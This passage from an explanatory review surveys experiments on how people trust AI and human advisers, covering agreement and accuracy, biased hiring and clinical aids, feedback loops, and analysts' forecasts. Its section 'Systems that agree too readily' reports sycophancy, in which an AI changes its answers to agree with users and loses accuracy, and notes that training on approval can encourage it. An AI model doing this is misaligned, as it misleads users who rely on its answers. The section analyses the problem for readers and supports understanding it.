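| Tool's accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Agreement rate | 66% | 91% |

A user who judges by agreement will trust the less accurate tool more. The independent tool could correct 27 of the user's 30 mistakes, but each correction looks to the user like an error by the tool. The other tool makes 25 errors, and the user can notice only the two that lead to a disagreement.

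An agreement rate of 91 per cent should make the user suspicious, because someone who is right 70 per cent of the time could not agree with any tool on more than 70 per cent of questions if the two made errors independently. But this warning helps only people who know their own accuracy. A user who wrongly believed they were right 95 per cent of the time would use the formula and get an accuracy of 96 per cent for the tool that shares their errors and 68 per cent for the independent one.

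Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment tested what people do when advisers' agreement and accuracy vary independently. Another 46 participants met four advisers, one for each combination of accuracy (80 or 60 per cent) and agreement with the participant (80 or 60 per cent). The adviser with 60 per cent accuracy and 80 per cent agreement agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong (83 per cent) than when the participant was right (79 per cent), so its agreement was weak evidence that the participant had made a mistake.

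Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on whether advisers agreed with them, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect. Accuracy did affect how far the advice shifted participants' answers, but less than agreement did. Participants may have learned something from their own confidence that they did not use when they rated the advisers.

A third experiment examined confidence directly. All three advisers were right about 70 per cent of the time and agreed with participants about 58 per cent of the time. When participants were right, one adviser agreed more often if they were confident, one agreed more often if they were unsure, and one agreed equally often in both cases. Participants who received no feedback rated the adviser who agreed more when they were confident as the most trustworthy. Their trust in this adviser was significantly higher than in the one who agreed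 equally often, but not significantly higher than in the one who agreed more when they were unsure. This supports the idea that people give more weight to agreement when they are confident, though the full pattern of results does not fit it.

### Agreement with algorithms

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers had human faces and voices. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, looked for a similar effect with machine learning models. In three randomised experiments, they found that when people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them on questions where they felt confident. The strength of this effect depended on how confident people were when the model disagreed with them.

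Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much less evidence that agreement affects reliance. (Homophily is the tendency to favour sources that resemble oneself.) The study's 493 participants read descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years. After each prediction, they saw an algorithm's estimate and could change their answer.

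The first 15 cases included ten hard ones on which two equally accurate algorithms disagreed. The researchers switched between the algorithms so that the answer shown matched the participant's on nine, five or one of the ten. They then measured reliance on a single algorithm over 15 new cases. Without feedback, participants who had seen five matches relied on the algorithm somewhat more than those who had seen one, though the main analysis gave only weak evidence of this. Those who had seen nine matches did not rely on it more than those who had seen five. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored an algorithm that almost always agreed with them because it seemed redundant.

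The choice of hard cases may also explain why agreement had little effect. Participants were right on only 45 per cent of them, slightly worse than chance, so agreement with their answers was no sign that an algorithm was accurate, and they were right to give it little weight, whether or not they knew why. Lu and Yin studied agreement on questions where people felt confident, where it should have more effect.

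Agreement from the algorithm made Fogliato and colleagues' participants more confident in their own ability to predict rearrest. Without feedback, their confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after five matches than after one. It was another 0.17 points higher after nine, though the evidence for this second increase was weaker. The algorithm matched their answers on these cases by design, so the agreement gave them no reason to be more confident.

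### What feedback changes

Feedback weakened some of these effects but did not remove them all. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, participants who received feedback mainly based their trust ratings on accuracy. But when two advisers were equally accurate, these participants still gave higher ratings to the one who agreed with them more often, and followed that adviser's advice more.

In the third experiment, feedback partly reversed participants' preferences. They rated the adviser who backed their hesitant answers highest, and trusted this adviser significantly more than the one who backed their confident answers. This was a good preference, because support for a correct answer is most useful when someone might otherwise abandon it.

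Lu and Yin found that agreement influenced people differently once they had information about a model's overall performance. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence when participants learned the outcomes. This feedback also reduced their reliance on the algorithm. Among participants who had agreed with the algorithm only once, 76 per cent of later answers matched the algorithm's without feedback and 66 per cent did with it.

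People also care about which mistakes a system makes, even when they learn how often it is wrong. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) built decision aids that were equally accurate but made different errors. Some failed on questions that most people get wrong, some on questions that most people get right, and some at random. In the main experiment, 596 participants used one of them to estimate people's ages, predict whether defendants would reoffend, or predict whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. Participants got feedback on the first 25 cases but not on the next 25.

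Participants rated the aids with human-like errors about 6 percentage points more accurate than those that failed on easy questions, and more useful and predictable. When an aid disagreed with their first answer, they adopted its answer 43 per cent of the time if its errors were human-like and 26 per cent if it failed on easy questions. Accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between aids with human-like errors and aids with random errors, so participants may have penalised strange mistakes more than they rewarded familiar ones.

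The aids that failed on easy questions still changed more answers overall, because they disagreed with participants much more often. They also improved participants' accuracy slightly more. They could have helped much more if people had been more willing to accept their corrections, since the aids were right on the questions people find hard.

### Small biases and large differences in trust

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2025) presents an economic model in which people want to learn a series of facts from sources whose accuracy they do not know. They estimate each source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which draws on introspection or direct experience. In the model, small biases in that reasoning can lead to large differences in which sources people trust and what they believe.

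The agreement formula can illustrate the effect, although it is much simpler than the economists' model. Suppose Anna and Ben are each right 55 per cent of the time, and two newspapers are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, Anna and Ben would each agree with either paper on 52 per cent of questions. Now suppose Anna has a slight lean that raises her agreement with the first paper to 54 per cent and lowers it with the second to 50 per cent, and Ben has the opposite lean.

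If Anna assumes that her errors are independent of the papers', she will estimate the first paper's accuracy as (0.54 − 0.45)/0.10, or 90 per cent, and the second's as 50 per cent, no better than chance. Ben will reach the opposite conclusion. A shift of two points in agreement has become a shift of 20 points in estimated accuracy, because when people's own judgement is barely better than chance, small differences in agreement imply large differences in accuracy. Reading more will make Anna and Ben surer of their agreement rates but will not correct the mistake.

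Access to both papers will not help Anna much either, because she will ignore the one she thinks is worthless. Gentzkow and colleagues find that people can disagree about as much when they see diverse sources as when they see only sources that share their ideology. In their model, people may also become overconfident in their own reasoning.

Pescetelli and Yeung found a similar pattern in a computer simulation of people who repeatedly judged whether an event was of type A or type B. One group expected more As and the other more Bs, but the groups were equally accurate on average. Without feedback, members of each group came to trust one another more than they trusted the other group. The gap narrowed when they received feedback more often or when the evidence was clearer.

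### Why agreeing voices may add little evidence

Philosophers have studied how people can judge experts who know more than they do. Goldman (2001) set the terms of the debate in *Experts* by asking how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the novice can try either to settle the issue or to assess the experts' reliability. Goldman and his successors chose the second approach, since a novice is unlikely to settle a question that divides people with much more training.

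A novice who judges an expert by whether the two of them agree is using their own view of the issue to measure the expert's reliability. This can work for questions the novice knows something about, but it gives no guidance on the questions where the novice most needs an expert.

A novice could instead count the experts on each side. Goldman objected that agreement among many experts may be poor evidence, since they may agree only because they relied on the same information or on one another. Each additional expert adds evidence only to the extent that their opinion is independent of those the novice has already heard.

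Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert is right 80 per cent of the time. One expert's support makes the odds 4 to 1 that the claim is true. If three experts support it independently, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 per cent. If two of them only repeat what the third says, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

Between these extremes, a second expert who has heard the first might repeat true claims 90 per cent of the time and false ones 45 per cent of the time. The second expert's agreement then doubles the odds that a claim is true, to 8 to 1, even though the second expert depends on the first. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle of non-independence is not true in general and that his formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The value of another expert's agreement depends on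 how much more likely that expert is to support a true claim than a false one.

The same reasoning applies when a tool agrees with its user. The user in the table is right on 70 per cent of questions. The chance that the user is right rises to 95 per cent (63 in 66) when the independent tool agrees, but only to 75 per cent (68 in 91) when the tool that shares the user's errors agrees. A second AI system is limited as a check on the first for the same reason.

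An AI system can also present several of its own outputs as if they were separate opinions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to assess each car from its photographs, its specifications and both together. Every participant saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed. Participants received no feedback.

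When the separate assessments agreed, showing them made participants more likely to follow the advice. They followed correct advice 80 per cent of the time, up from 71 per cent, but rejected wrong advice 25 per cent of the time, down from 37.5 per cent. When the assessments disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

Participants seem to have treated agreement among the assessments as confirmation, although in this experiment it was not evidence that the advice was correct. All the assessments came from one model, so they could easily have shared the same mistakes. The figures for wrong advice are less certain because the assessments agreed on only eight cars for which the advice was wrong.

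### Systems that agree too readily

A conversational AI system can change its answer to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. It can do this only if it has some indication of what the user thinks, but people often reveal their opinion in how they word a question.

The independent tool is right 90 per cent of the time when it answers by itself, and the user is right 70 per cent of the time. The table shows what happens if the tool is given the user's answer first and switches to it in some of the cases where they disagree.

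| How often the tool gives way | Agreement rate | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% | 90% |
| Half of the time | 83% | 80% |
| Always | 100% | 70% |

The tool becomes less accurate because it drops more correct answers than wrong ones. A user who judged these versions by agreement would rank them in reverse order of accuracy. The version that always adopts the user's answer is only as accurate as the user, and its agreement adds no evidence, just as the experts who repeat another expert's opinion add none.

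If a user is more accurate than the tool, the tool's answers become more accurate when it defers to the user. But the user would gain nothing from a tool that always repeated their own opinion.

Giving more weight to the answers they are confident in does not protect people from a system that mostly defers to those who sound sure of themselves. Such a system will agree with them on the questions that count most in their estimate of its accuracy. Its agreement may also make them more confident, as agreement did in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, and they will then give its later agreement even more weight.

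Training on human approval can encourage this behaviour, just as it can favour subtle errors over obvious ones. If evaluators were no more accurate than this user and approved only answers that matched their own, they would prefer the version that always gives way, even though it is the least accurate of the three.

Agreement can also make a system seem impartial. People who regard their own position as neutral will see no bias in a system that shares it, and may think that a neutral system leans the other way. All ten models that Guey and colleagues tested leaned the same way on each workplace topic, and users who share those leanings might never notice them. An over-agreeable system could seem impartial even to people with opposite views, because it would lean toward each of them. They might discover this only by comparing the answers they got.

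## What biased advice does to decisions

A user who doesn't notice that a tool is biased can carry the bias into their own decisions. Researchers have studied this by building systems with a known bias and comparing people who receive the advice with people who don't. Some have also measured people's judgement once they no longer had the advice, to see whether the bias persisted.

### An aid that was always wrong about one kind of case

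Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to decide from images of tissue samples whether patients had a fictitious disease. Each sample contained dark and light cells. A majority of dark cells meant disease for about half of the students, and a majority of light cells did for the rest. Everyone practised their rule before starting the task.

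The students then classified 60 samples, ten at each of six mixtures of dark and light cells. One group worked alone. The other saw a label reading "positive" or "negative" above each sample, supposedly from an AI system. The label was right for 50 samples and wrong for the ten with 40 per cent dark cells. None of these ten appeared in the first ten trials, so this group saw only correct advice at first.

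Unassisted students misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten samples, while assisted students misclassified 2.21. The wrong labels roughly tripled the errors, although assisted students still got almost eight of the ten right on average. The standard deviation in the assisted group was 3.17, larger than the mean, which suggests that many students made few or no errors while some followed the aid most of the time.

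Assisted students who made more of these errors also rated the aid as more accurate (*r* = 0.56), as would be expected if people count unnoticed errors as successes. A student who recognised all ten wrong labels would have thought the aid was right 50 times out of 60 (83 per cent), while one who recognised none would have thought it was right every time.

But the correlation does not prove that the unnoticed bias kept trust high. Students who trusted the aid from the start may have looked at the samples less carefully and so made more errors, which is closer to how Vicente and Matute interpret the result. Others may have copied the labels to save effort and then rated the aid highly to justify doing so. The researchers asked for ratings only at the end. To separate these explanations, they would have had to measure trust before the first wrong label and record which wrong labels each student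 noticed.

### Biased shortlists

Every sample in the tissue task had a correct answer, but in hiring, several candidates may be equally good. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The researchers had matched these four for quality and indicated race through names and membership of student or community groups. The fifth was unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying attention.

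Participants made their first choice without advice. They then received neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. The severely biased system recommended candidates from only one of the two groups.

Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one group by two to one. These are the results for high-status jobs:

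| Advice | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-status jobs, 85 per cent of shortlists had a white majority when severely biased advice favoured white candidates, compared with 14 per cent when it favoured the other candidates.

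The 90 per cent figure is the share of shortlists with two white candidates out of three, not white candidates' share of all the places, which rose from about 50 to 63 per cent. Because the four candidates were equally qualified, participants gave up nothing by letting the AI break a tie. Following the AI in this way is reasonable in a single decision, but an employer who makes a thousand decisions this way will discriminate. The experiment does not show that people would pass over a better candidate on the AI's advice.

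### Did people resist when the bias was obvious?

Kyra Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji likewise write in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) that participants pushed back only when the bias was extreme and unmistakable.

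Participants' choices differed significantly from the AI's only under severe bias, which seems to support this. But the same pattern could appear even if nobody noticed the bias, and the main analysis does not measure whether anyone did. Suppose participants follow the AI 81 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random. When every recommendation favours white candidates, about 90 per cent of the shortlists will have a white majority, 10 points below the AI's rate. When 74 per cent of recommendations do, the figure will be 69 per cent, 5 points below. The gap is about twice as large under severe bias, even though participants follow the AI equally often in both cases.

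Participants' figure under moderate bias was 75 per cent, which fits Wilson's reading better than this one, but the estimates are too imprecise to decide between them. A 24-point gap between neutral advice and moderate bias towards non-white candidates was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

There is better evidence that resistance depends on how familiar the bias is. Among participants who said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them, severe bias changed choices by an average of about 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, such as white men in high-status jobs, and by 49 points when it ran against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias matching common stereotypes is easier to notice. This analysis was exploratory, but if the explanation is right, people are most exposed to biases that nobody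 has taught them to look for, including ones specific to AI systems.

Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates once they noticed the bias.

Inattention may have increased the AI's influence. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of trials, and the researchers excluded those trials. They also dropped 429 trials because the system had made recommendations at the wrong rates. Hiring experience did not help predict participants' choices, but few professional recruiters probably took part, and Wilson and colleagues call for studies of them.

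### Clinicians with a biased model

Professional training did not prevent a similar effect in medicine. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

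The clinicians assessed two patients without help, then six with predictions from an AI model. The researchers used a standard model for three of the six and deliberately biased models for the other three. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or about one more wrong assessment in every nine. Clinicians made three assessments for each patient, according to The Hospitalist, so this amounts to about one more error for every three patients.

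If these effects carried over to ordinary practice, bias in only about one case in five would cancel a model's benefits. At that rate, four standard predictions would add 11.6 points (4 × 2.9), and one biased prediction would take away 11.3. A hospital that measured only the average effect on accuracy might conclude that the model made no difference, even though it was harming the patients it was biased about.

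Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were coloured maps showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Anyone who understood the maps could have seen that the model was using the wrong evidence.

The study found no clear benefit from explanations. Clinicians who saw them lost 9.1 points of accuracy with the biased models, compared with 11.3 for those who didn't. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, does not rule out that explanations recovered more than half of the loss.

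The maps gave clinicians information about the model's method, but it was hard to use. A bright patch over the spine marks an area the model relied on, but the clinician still has to work out that the model was estimating the patient's age. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, similarly said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. The clinicians in the study also had only three biased predictions to learn from.

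### Errors that remain after the aid has gone

Vicente and Matute ran a second and third experiment to test whether people would keep making the aid's errors without it. In the second, 100 participants classified 60 samples with the biased aid and then 25 without it, while another 99 never had the aid. In the third, 197 participants did the task both with and without the aid, some starting with it and others without it. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the aid always got wrong.

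| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: aid, then no aid | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no aid in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: aid, then no aid | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no aid, then aid | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, removing the aid halved the errors, but people who had used it still made more than three times as many as those who had not. In Experiment 3, the drop in errors after the aid was removed was not statistically significant. In both experiments, errors also increased while people were using the aid, which suggests that they checked the samples less as they got used to it.

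Vicente and Matute expected people who first practised alone to resist the aid better, but the last row of the table shows no sign of this. These participants had classified 93 per cent of the difficult samples correctly by themselves, yet accepted more than a third of the wrong labels once the aid appeared.

The errors may have continued because people who had stopped examining the samples needed time to start again, or because they had learned a new rule from the aid. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which neither the instructions nor the aid had given an answer. In Experiment 3, people who had already used the aid classified an average of 3.7 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. Experiment 2 found a smaller difference. People had probably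 learned something from the aid, since slowness to resume checking would not explain why they favored one answer on samples that had no right answer.

Vicente and Matute describe this as a long-term influence, but participants did the second phase straight after the first, so the experiments did not test whether the errors would last until the next day.

In Experiment 2, 58 per cent of assisted participants said they had detected errors in the advice. People who made more errors again rated the aid as more accurate (*r* = 0.61). In Experiment 3, 81 per cent said they had detected errors, and there was almost no correlation (*r* = 0.06). This fits the idea that a bias sustains trust only as long as people don't notice it. However, everyone in Experiment 3 also worked without the aid, which may have affected how they judged it.

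People noticed some of the aid's errors but still repeated them, with error rates at least as high in Experiment 3 as in Experiment 2. Someone can know that an aid makes mistakes without knowing that it always makes the same one. In 2026, Vicente and Matute followed up by testing whether warnings help.

Inherited errors also make a user's agreement with a tool weaker evidence that the tool is accurate. An analyst who has spent months reading summaries that underplay interviews may start giving interviews less weight, and their judgement would then no longer be an independent check on the summaries.

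### Biases that grow through repeated use

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people into an AI system and back into other people. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new groups as more sad.

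The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", it learned a 3-point lean. When they trained it on random answers with the same lean, it classified every group as sad. If nothing in the images predicts the answer, the best strategy is to always give the more common one, which is right 53 per cent of the time.

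New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad" 51 per cent of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61 per cent in the last. Another set of participants, who saw other people's answers instead, showed no significant increase.

The network's answers were more biased than people's, and participants were also more likely to adopt them, changing their minds in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network but only 11 per cent of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, or a person's answers as an AI's, participants' bias increased less than it had with the correctly labelled network, so both the answers and the AI label contributed to the increase.

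A second task separated systematic bias from random error. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right, working with three algorithms in turn. One was accurate, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one was wrong by as much but in either direction. Participants always gave their own estimate first.

Only the biased algorithm made participants' estimates consistently biased. Their estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 before they used any algorithm. This was a small fraction of the algorithm's bias, but participants had seen only 30 trials. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, participants' bias averaged 5 points and grew over time. The accurate algorithm, by contrast, made people's own estimates more accurate.

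Participants' errors began to lean in one direction with the biased algorithm, but the average size of those errors did not change significantly. Someone who tracked only error size would have missed the change. Participants also underestimated the biased algorithm's influence. They said the accurate algorithm had affected them more, but the researchers measured equally large effects from both.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants who looked at these pictures became more likely to choose a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, while those who looked at abstract patterns did not.

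Learning from a biased system can be reasonable. Glickman and Sharot point out that someone who believes an AI is better at a task has good reason to move towards its answers. The mistake is in that belief, and correcting it requires evidence from outside the AI's answers.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that biases will compound because biased decisions become training data for the next model, which then influences more people. Glickman and Sharot tested one pass around this loop, from people to a network and back to people. They did not train a new network on the more biased answers, so their study does not show whether the bias would keep growing.

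### When people override the advice

People do not always reproduce an AI's errors. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. Some of the best evidence that people can resist bad advice comes from a real workplace.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline and decided which reports to investigate. A tool gave each report a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers could later compare them with the correct ones. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

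The screeners knew what the caller had said, so a low score for an alarming call could look wrong at once. Participants in the hiring experiment had no comparable information for judging the recommendation, because the qualified candidates were equally good and nothing in their résumés contradicted it.

Independent information is not enough by itself to stop people from following biased advice, though. Participants could see the tissue samples, and people who worked alone classified them well. But participants could finish the task by copying the labels, and they lost nothing by being wrong. A call screener has to deal with the call whatever its score, and may have to answer for the decision if a child is harmed.

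The clinicians had training and independent evidence, but the evidence was ambiguous, as their 73 per cent accuracy without AI shows. They were also using an unfamiliar model on imaginary shifts, while the screeners used their tool in their daily work and had time to learn how it behaved. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) lists a person's ability to form a mental picture of a model as one of the factors that matter when people and AI systems make decisions together. No one has varied all these conditions in a single experiment, so it is uncertain which of them caused the difference.

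Recruiters who deliberate for themselves can make a fairer shortlist than a biased AI. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice. But drawing up a list before looking at the AI's helps only if the recruiter is willing to keep the original. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the AI's response, yet their first answers still became more biased as the experiment went on. Deliberating first gives less protection once earlier advice has changed how a person sees the candidates.

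The screeners also faced biased scores. A faulty score for one family can clash with what the screener knows about that family, but a small bias against every family from one neighbourhood would not. A screener who was excellent at catching faulty scores could therefore still follow biased ones for years.

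## Analysts in intelligence and cybersecurity

A hotline screener can at least compare a risk score with what the caller said. Intelligence analysts often have less evidence to check an AI tool's output against. They judge what a foreign government intends or why a ceasefire failed, and they may never learn whether they were right, so they have few chances to notice if the tool misleads them.

### What feedback analysts get

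Many intelligence judgements are hard to score for accuracy. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 3,881 judgements that Middle East and Africa analysts in a Canadian government unit made between 2005 and 2011. About a quarter were explanations of past or current events, which later events may never confirm or refute. Another 15 per cent were conditional, such as a forecast of what a government would do if it lost an election, which can't be checked if the government wins.

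The rest were ordinary forecasts, but some were too vague to express as a probability and others had ambiguous outcomes. After a few further exclusions, the researchers scored 1,514 judgements, or 39 per cent of the total. This unit kept unusually good records. Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organisations seldom measure their accuracy, partly because analysts rarely state numerical probabilities and nobody routinely records outcomes.

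Analysts also have to wait to learn whether a forecast was right. Some of the Canadian forecasts were for events about a year away, and by the time the outcome is known, an analyst may have moved to another subject and forgotten which parts of a report came from an AI tool.

A warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose analysts warn of 20 attacks, and 15 would take place if nobody reacted. The government strengthens its defences and deters nine of those attacks, so six take place. Only 30 per cent of the warnings then appear correct, although 75 per cent were. An AI tool that helped to produce them would look much less accurate than it was.

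Reports also become sources for later reports. If an AI summary leaves out interviews that contradict official statistics, the analyst's briefing may leave them out too, and colleagues may cite the briefing. Anyone who later searches the archive will find several documents that agree but all depend on one summary, and will have even less reason to suspect the omission.

The shortage of feedback also affects analysts' own methods. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the profession's standards of good practice come more from prominent insiders than from systematic testing. They suggest that some recommended practices may make analysis worse.

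### Alerts and missed attacks

Security analysts who sort alerts about possible attacks on a computer network get faster feedback, but mostly about false alarms. They may discover within minutes that suspicious traffic was a scheduled backup. If the tool misses an attack, they have no alert to investigate. Some missed attacks become obvious later, such as when criminals demand a ransom, but spies who copy files try to stay hidden.

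This can mislead a team that adjusts its tool. Suppose a network suffers 25 attacks a month, and the team makes the tool less sensitive to reduce false alarms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 300 |
| False alarms | 980 | 288 |
| Attacks detected | 20 | 12 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 13 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2% | 4% |
| Share of attacks detected | 80% | 48% |

The team can see that false alarms have fallen by more than two-thirds and that alerts are twice as likely to be real. It may also detect fewer attacks and conclude that the network has become safer. Missed attacks, like other unnoticed errors, count as successes for the tool unless someone discovers them.

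### When someone keeps score

Forecasts about world politics can be very accurate, at least when they are specific enough to score. The 15 Canadian analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside the division later determined what had happened. Mandel and Barnes found that the analysts had judged the actual outcome more likely than not in 94 per cent of the forecasts.

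They also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The unit scored 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240.

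The scores also showed that the analysts were systematically underconfident, a bias that no single forecast could have revealed. When they gave an event a 75 per cent chance, about 90 per cent would have been closer. Their probabilities were typically 12.7 percentage points from the observed frequencies. Moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent reduced the gap to 4.6 points, but the researchers chose this correction using the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

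The excluded cases do not seem to explain the good results. When Mandel and Barnes gave partial scores to ambiguous outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090, and when they treated vague forecasts as 50 per cent, it was 0.097. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which extended this research to 3,622 forecasts, again found good calibration and underconfidence in the 2,013 that the researchers could code. It found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

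Researchers can score other forecasters in the same way. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes competitions that the US intelligence community commissioned between 2011 and 2015, in which five university groups tried to get the best Brier scores. One group collected forecasts from volunteers around the world. The same scoring would work for analysts who use AI tools, but only for judgements with clear outcomes. A bias in how a tool explains past events could go entirely undetected.

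### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Unlike forecasters, who can wait for an outcome, people who identify military targets may have only seconds to decide. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people use advice in such a task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

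After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn measured background with a single index that combined questions about knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a form of beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI rely on it too much.

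The switching rate alone cannot establish this, because it combines people who accepted good advice with those who accepted bad advice. The estimate for the top of the index is also based on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, while the highest scores were close to 0.9.

Participants were also more likely to switch when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" than that testing was still under way. The difference was only about 2 percentage points for both AI and human advisers. With AI advice, the difference was larger among people who already had above-average trust in AI.

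The researchers chose which advice would be right or wrong independently of the description, so the description did not indicate accuracy. Participants could not know this, and it was reasonable for them to give more weight to an adviser that seemed better tested. But a company could make the same claim to increase reliance on its system, whether or not the testing had improved the system.

### West Point cadets and the public

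In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate the harm of wrong advice because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

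The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4 per cent of the rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they treat these rejections as algorithm aversion. The real rate of aversion is probably lower. The number of rounds in the analysis is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, so the rejections probably include cases where people kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed.

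Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser was well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young people from the earlier survey. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, so the result shows only that cadets paid attention to claims about testing. They may have been following good practice, but the experiment gave them no way to check the claims.

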